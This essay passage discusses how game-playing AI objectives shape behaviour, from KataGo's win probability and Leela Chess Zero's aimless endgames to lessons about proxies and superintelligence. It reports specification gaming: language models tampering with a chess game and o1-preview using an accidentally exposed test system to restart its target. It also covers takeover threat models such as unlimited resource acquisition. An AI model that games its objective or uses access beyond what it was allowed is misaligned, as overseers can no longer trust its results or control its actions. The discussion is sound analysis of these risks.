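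Players in these discussions also disagreed about which number to trust, the win probability or the score lead. TelegraphGo, a 4-dan amateur, argued that win probability shows which move is easier for a program playing another program, and that neither number shows what is easy for people. In *Board evaluations unbiased by komi*, a participant suggested adjusting the komi until KataGo's win probability was close to 50% and using that komi to estimate the lead. He reasoned that the win probability should be more accurate because winning was the network's main training target, but he wasn't sure, since KataGo also trains on the score. These are amateurs' opinions, and professionals may weigh the two numbers differently.

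Some researchers who use KataGo's analysis still rely on win probability alone. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned Go from 10 million positions that KataGo had analyzed. In the second stage of training, its reward depended on how its move ranked by KataGo's win probability. A top-ten move started with a reward of 1 for first place, 0.8 for second or third and 0.6 for the rest, with deductions for a wrong estimate of the win probability. If all ten moves win 99.9% of the time, their order may be mostly noise, but it still changes the reward by up to 0.4. A move that gives up ten points could then receive a higher reward than one that keeps them.

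### Aimless play in won chess endings

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so there is no margin to maximize. Leela Chess Zero, a program that volunteers adapted from Leela Zero, learned from these results, as AlphaZero did. A checkmate after five more moves was worth no more than one after fifty. In won endings, the program often moved its pieces back and forth or gave some away, which users called "shuffling" or "trolling". Smith described this as the chess equivalent of slack play in Go.

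A user in *Leela endgame training?* reported that the program played an elementary queen ending "in a completely aimless manner" even though it had access to tablebases, databases of solved endings. Another user blamed how its networks were trained. Once a training game reached a five-piece ending, the developers replaced the game's eventual result with the correct one from a tablebase. This taught the network which positions were won, but not how to make progress in them.

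According to the same user, Leela Chess Zero shuffled its pieces until the game was close to a draw under the fifty-move rule, then won. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Until the limit is near, a wasted move doesn't change the result, so the program has no reason to avoid it. Redmond reportedly saw something similar in AlphaGo's self-play games, where the winning side stopped losing points before it lost its lead.

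Users disagreed about whether this behavior cost any games. In 2020, the user 123 started a discussion titled *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* One participant complained that giving away pieces threw away chances to win. Another, glbchess64, replied that Leela gives up pieces when it estimates that the result won't change, and that ratings depend on results, not on pieces. Dietrich Kappe, who had trained networks specifically for endgames, agreed that the results were good but called the games "just ugly."

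Smith raised a better objection, about a drawn game in which Leela had given up its queen. The move didn't matter against a perfect opponent, but a human might have made a mistake if the queen had stayed on the board. The argument is weaker for a won position, since the program needs no further mistakes from its opponent.

Leela could also misjudge which moves kept the win. A user in *Endgame analysis* thought it sometimes gave up a win when it had many ways to win. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) found such errors very rare in simple endings. They tested every position with three or four pieces in which the choice of move could change the result, apart from trivial endings. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes with three pieces. With four, it made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000.

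Haque and colleagues counted any move that kept the win as correct, however much it delayed checkmate, so these figures don't measure aimless play. A series of such moves could still lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule, and the researchers left open how often that would happen.

### Predicting how many moves are left

In chess, the nearest equivalent of KataGo's score reward would be a bonus for captured pieces. Kappe once added small bonuses for material and for advancing pawns, and called the resulting play "semi-pleasing." glbchess64 recalled that earlier attempts to make the endgames look better had weakened the program. Material is also a less reliable guide than points are in Go, because the player with more points at the end of a Go game always wins, while a chess player with more pieces can still be checkmated.

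The developers instead gave the network another output, the moves-left head, which predicts how long the game will last. They announced support for it in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). They hoped it would guide the search to shorter wins, and that using it in training games would teach the network itself not to shuffle.

Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* explains how the search uses the prediction. Q is the program's estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If Q is above a threshold, a move that shortens the game receives the bonus

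min(slope × moves saved, cap) × (k₀ + k₁|Q| + k₂Q²)

where the slope, the cap and the three constants k are settings. If Q is equally far below zero, the bonus goes to moves that make the game longer, so a losing program has a reason to resist. Between the thresholds the game is still undecided and its length has no effect.

In one set of settings that users tested in 2020, the bonus had a slope of 0.007, a cap of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, with k₁ = 1 and the other two constants zero. If Q is 0.95, a move that saves ten moves receives 0.007 × 10 × 0.95 = 0.067. In a position where a draw is very unlikely, this equals 3.3 percentage points of win probability. The current settings have a threshold of 0.8 and a cap of 0.03, or at most 1.5 percentage points, so the program now takes much less risk to win quickly. The cap, like the flattening of KataGo's curve, prevents a very large gain from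 outweighing the result.

The available match results don't show whether the bonus makes the program stronger. Lothar, a member of a German computer chess forum, reposted another user's results from a series of 100-game matches against Stockfish 11, a leading chess program. Five networks with moves-left settings scored between 50.5 and 54.5 points, and an older version of Leela without them scored 48.5. The best and worst results differ by less than twice the statistical error. The networks also differed, so the newer ones may have been better regardless of the bonus. Both sides had tablebases for positions with up to six pieces, which would have hidden much of any improvement in simple endings.

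Brian Richardson wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* in 2021 that the moves-left head didn't appear to add strength but tended to reduce the trolling. Earlier that year, Kappe had compared it to KataGo's techniques and said the project lacked the experiments to tell whether it had helped. The developers still considered it worth using in important matches. *Leela Chess Zero* lists a cap of 0.1 and a slope of 0.0088 among the program's settings for the final of season 21 of TCEC, a championship for chess programs.

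## What people have concluded about objectives and machine behavior, 2016–2026

People began to draw general lessons from AlphaGo's odd moves before its match against Lee Sedol was over. After game two, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, listed about ten of them in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). AlphaGo gave him a real example of ideas he usually explained with imaginary machines. After AlphaGo lost game four, he added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written.

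### Points as a proxy for winning

One of Yudkowsky's lessons was that a program's behavior follows the objective its designers gave it, which may not be the one onlookers assume. DeepMind had not put territory into AlphaGo's objective, and the moves that maximized its chance of winning didn't always produce a visible lead in territory. Many people expected a strong player to build such a lead, since that seems the obvious way to make sure of a win. Irpan wrote after game four that computers are only good at maximizing exactly defined objectives, so people have to define one that makes the machine do what they want.

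DeepMind gave AlphaGo an objective that matched the rules of Go, under which the margin of victory doesn't matter. Points are a proxy for winning, a quantity that people track because it usually rises with what they want and is easier to measure. Commentators who objected to AlphaGo's slack moves were judging it by points, while the program was maximizing its chance of winning.

Yudkowsky also claimed that at this level of play, the chance of winning is not strongly correlated with territory that people can see. This claim is too strong, because points lose their value only when the lead is large compared with the remaining uncertainty.

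He also wondered whether AlphaGo's close-looking games were a sign of superhuman play or a quirk of Monte Carlo programs, and he expected later programs to settle the question. The evidence now favors the quirk. Narrow wins result from ignoring the margin of victory, whatever the program's strength. Crazy Stone and MoGo already won by small margins when they were no stronger than good amateurs, while KataGo, which is stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee, plays for larger margins.

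VentureBeat took the half-point win over Ke Jie as a sign of how hard it is to understand the decisions of neural networks. The win is a weak example, because Crazy Stone also gave up points when it was ahead, without a neural network, and the objective of maximizing the probability of winning explains the habit. The networks matter for explaining why AlphaGo chose one winning move over another.

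*Chess bots do not have goals* argues against saying that a program is "trying to win" at all. After training, a chess program receives no reward for winning, and it doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes or look for more games to win. But AlphaGo's objective can explain its moves even if the program has no desires, because the objective shaped both the training and the search. The argument is still a good reason not to expect AlphaGo to pursue wins outside the game it is playing.

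### When the objective is the poor proxy

In other cases, the written objective doesn't capture what people want. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies a stated objective but defeats its purpose. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some language models tampered with the game when they were told to win against a strong chess program but not told to do so by playing chess.

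Yudkowsky discusses an earlier case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). OpenAI was testing how well its model o1-preview could break into computers. In one exercise, the model had to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found that OpenAI had accidentally left part of the test system open, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. It completed the task without showing the skill the exercise was meant to test. A reader replied that modifying and restarting the target would be an unsurprising solution to such an exercise unless the rules forbade it.

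The difference from AlphaGo lies in how well the written objective matches the purpose:

| Case | Written objective | Purpose | Did the behavior serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo in a match | Win the game | Win the game | Yes, even when it gave up points safely |
| Language models at chess | Win the game | Win by playing chess | No |
| o1-preview's exercise | Obtain the hidden text | Exploit the weakness in the program | No |
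| A Go program used for teaching | Win the game | Show good moves at any score | Only in part |

AlphaGo could only play legal moves or resign, so DeepMind didn't have to tell it not to tamper with the board. The language models could do much more, so their instructions would have had to rule out many more actions.

AlphaGo's objective, maximizing the probability of winning, suits a match but can be a poor proxy for what people want in other settings. Giving up ten points without endangering the win does no harm in a match, but it sets a bad example for a student.

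### When a weak-looking move is evidence of weakness

Yudkowsky argued that if an expert thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, people should conclude that the expert misjudged one of the two moves. He wrote that AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but that people could no more spot its errors than they could spot a profitable pattern in stock prices by eye.

That depends on how often the program errs and how often the expert mistakes a sound move for an error. In the following invented example, the expert notices 90% of real errors in every situation.

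| Situation | Moves that are errors | Sound moves the expert criticizes | Chance that a criticized move is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even game | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Program ahead, expert counts points | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Program behind and playing bad threats | 30% | 10% | 79% |

Experts judge moves by points, so their criticism of a program that is ahead is poor evidence that it has made a mistake. They are usually right, though, once the program has started to play bad threats, as AlphaGo did in game four against Lee. After its estimated chance of winning fell in that game, professionals thought it was playing badly, and Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go in his life, thought one of its moves was awful.

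Yudkowsky accepted much of this after the game. He said AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs," and that a few of its moves really were stupid, though many only looked that way. He still thought his original claim applied to chess programs, which had been far stronger than people for years.

A move that looks pointless can also be harmless because the game is already lost. Irpan once tested Monte Carlo tree search on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent had two ways to complete a row, his program blocked neither and placed two of its own marks in a row elsewhere. Blocking one threat would still have allowed the other, although it looked as if the program had missed both.

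A move doesn't reveal everything a program has learned. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of programs that play the board game Hex, notes that a network may encode information that the program doesn't use. The study therefore examines both the networks and the moves. Similarly, when a Go program gives up points, an observer can infer that the margin had little influence on its choice, but not that its network contains no information about the margin.

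Explaining a program's move by its objective can excuse a real error. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2024 essay described an attack on KataGo in which the opponent held a small territory and KataGo was about to control a much larger one. KataGo passed, which seemed harmless because its estimated chance of winning was about the same whether it moved or not. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and won because of a quirk in the scoring rules.

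Any blunder could be excused by saying that the program was maximizing its probability of winning, so the objective alone doesn't show that a strange move was sound. To judge the move, an observer also needs the program's estimates of that probability and an independent check of them.

After game four, a journalist asked what would happen if a medical program recommended something that looked wrong and doctors hesitated to question it, as Go experts had hesitated to question AlphaGo. According to Irpan, Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype and that health care would require stringent testing. Testing could show how often a program errs and how often doctors wrongly object. But a doctor might be right to object even if the program maximized its objective perfectly, because the objective could omit something the patient cares about, whereas winning is all that counts in a Go match.

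### Would a powerful winner leave something for others?

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay disputed the argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but he won't give a stranger that much merely because he can afford it. A machine that could use all the sunlight would do slightly worse if it left some for Earth, so it would need a reason to leave any.

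He used the chess program Stockfish to argue that capable systems don't hold back by default. In his view, Stockfish fights for every pawn because doing so is implicit in a general search for a win. He allowed that someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once a win is certain, but wrote that "it's not simpler to build."

Readers replied with examples of programs that behave this way without being designed to. One was HexHex, a Hex program somewhat like AlphaGo, which often delays a certain win. Its developers tried penalizing long routes to victory, but depending on the size of the penalty, this either had no effect or made the program weaker. Another reader cited Redmond's observation that AlphaGo lost points in its self-play games.

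The readers were right on this narrow point. AlphaGo could give up points without a rule that made it do so, while SAI, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero needed added mechanisms to avoid similar waste. When a program learns only from results, the simpler version is often the one that gives things away.

Stockfish probably behaves differently from AlphaGo because its evaluations keep rising after a win is practically certain. One of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested a rule that would have Stockfish give up a pawn if its evaluation is above +20 and will stay above +15. On a scale of win probability, both values would be close to 1. On Stockfish's scale, +20 is clearly better, which favors keeping the pawn.

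The readers also disputed whether Stockfish is as stubborn as Yudkowsky claimed. One posted two games in which they had captured five and six of its pawns. Another replied that this was possible only because the player gave up any chance of winning, like someone selling dollar bills for 90 cents. A third pointed out that the player finished the second game with only three pawns to Stockfish's two. The captures are poor evidence that Stockfish gives pawns away, since it may have been trading them for something more useful.

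### Indifference, regard and the cost of taking

A player who leaves points to an opponent may simply have no use for them, or may want the opponent to have them. A small formula separates the two. Suppose a program values each move at

p + w × (points left to the opponent)

where p is its win probability and w is the value it places on the opponent's points. For AlphaGo, w is zero. Suppose a second program has w = 0.001, so leaving ten points is worth one percentage point of win probability. If the ten points make no difference to the result, either program may leave them. If taking them would raise the win probability from 99.0% to 99.5%, AlphaGo should take them, provided its search can detect the difference. The second program should still leave them, because it values the gift at more than the half percentage point it would gain.

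When AlphaGo gives up a point without lowering its chance of winning, that isn't evidence that it cares about its opponent. The opponent can't count on getting such points, because when several moves win, AlphaGo may take any particular point or leave it. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Even if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he would be very unlikely to pick the one that a particular stranger wanted.

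A winner may also leave something alone because the downsides of taking it outweigh the gain. A reader of the essay noted that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, since even a small downside can outweigh the benefit. The reader thought an AI might leave people alone for the same reason. AlphaGo similarly gives up points when fighting over them would endanger the win. But this protects the opponent only while the opponent can still cause trouble.

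AlphaGo is a counterexample to the idea that a powerful program must take everything it can. We can learn much less from it about a superintelligence, because surplus points are useless to AlphaGo once it has secured the win, and it can't carry them into another game, whereas energy is useful for almost any purpose. Yudkowsky argued that a system with many goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always advance slightly. If so, its goals would never be fully satisfied, unlike AlphaGo's, and it would have a reason to take Earth's sunlight too.

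Some readers placed more hope in AI caring about people, citing an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a superintelligence might care about them a little. Another reader replied that caring a little might not be enough if keeping people alive took a lot of resources. AlphaGo provides no evidence on this question, because its objective gave the opponent's interests no weight.

### Limited goals and the pursuit of certainty

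In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a limited goal can lead an agent to use unlimited resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, summarizes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it still gains more by checking the count than by stopping.

Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for the danger that an AI would turn most available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense. A summary of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists this as one way a small error in a very powerful system's goal could lead to catastrophe.

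An article published by the Future of Life Institute makes the same argument using the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. If the broom estimates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full and has resources left over, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an action that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to the expected value. The gain is very small, but the agent has a reason to forgo it only if the objective subtracts more than 0.0009 for taking the action. An objective that counts only paperclips subtracts nothing for the resources the agent uses.

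AlphaGo's goal is limited in that it gets no extra reward for winning by more points. This limit leads it to choose moves that reduce the risk of losing over moves that gain points, even when it is already likely to win.

AlphaGo resembles Bostrom's paperclip agent less when its win is almost certain, because its search can no longer detect small increases in the chance of winning. More precise estimates would reveal some of these, but a program that could calculate the whole game would rate all winning moves equally. Bostrom's agent may never reach that point, because it can always doubt its count of the paperclips.

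AlphaGo also gains safety by giving up points, whereas Bostrom's agent gains it by acquiring resources. This is partly because AlphaGo's estimates don't allow for its own blind spots. A participant in Spight and Novack's discussion suggested that extra points could protect a program against such errors, and might be worth more than the win probability it gives up to keep them. A program that took this into account would collect a larger reserve, as Bostrom's agent does, though it could only collect points on the board and not more computers.

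When members of the reading group discussed ways to make a limited goal safer, one proposed letting the agent stop once it is about 89 to 95% certain, and restricting its computation, energy and space. The same person acknowledged that Bostrom had considered similar measures and thought constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

Stopping at "good enough" is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A Go program that accepted any move with a win probability of at least 95% would give up win probability above that threshold as readily as AlphaGo gives up points. In the earlier example of a complicated position, it could choose either option, losing almost one game in twenty if it kept the complications and about one in forty if it simplified.

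Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a satisficing goal might build another AI that maximizes, since that would also be good enough. Researchers can't test this objection with Go programs, because no move in Go lets a program build another AI.
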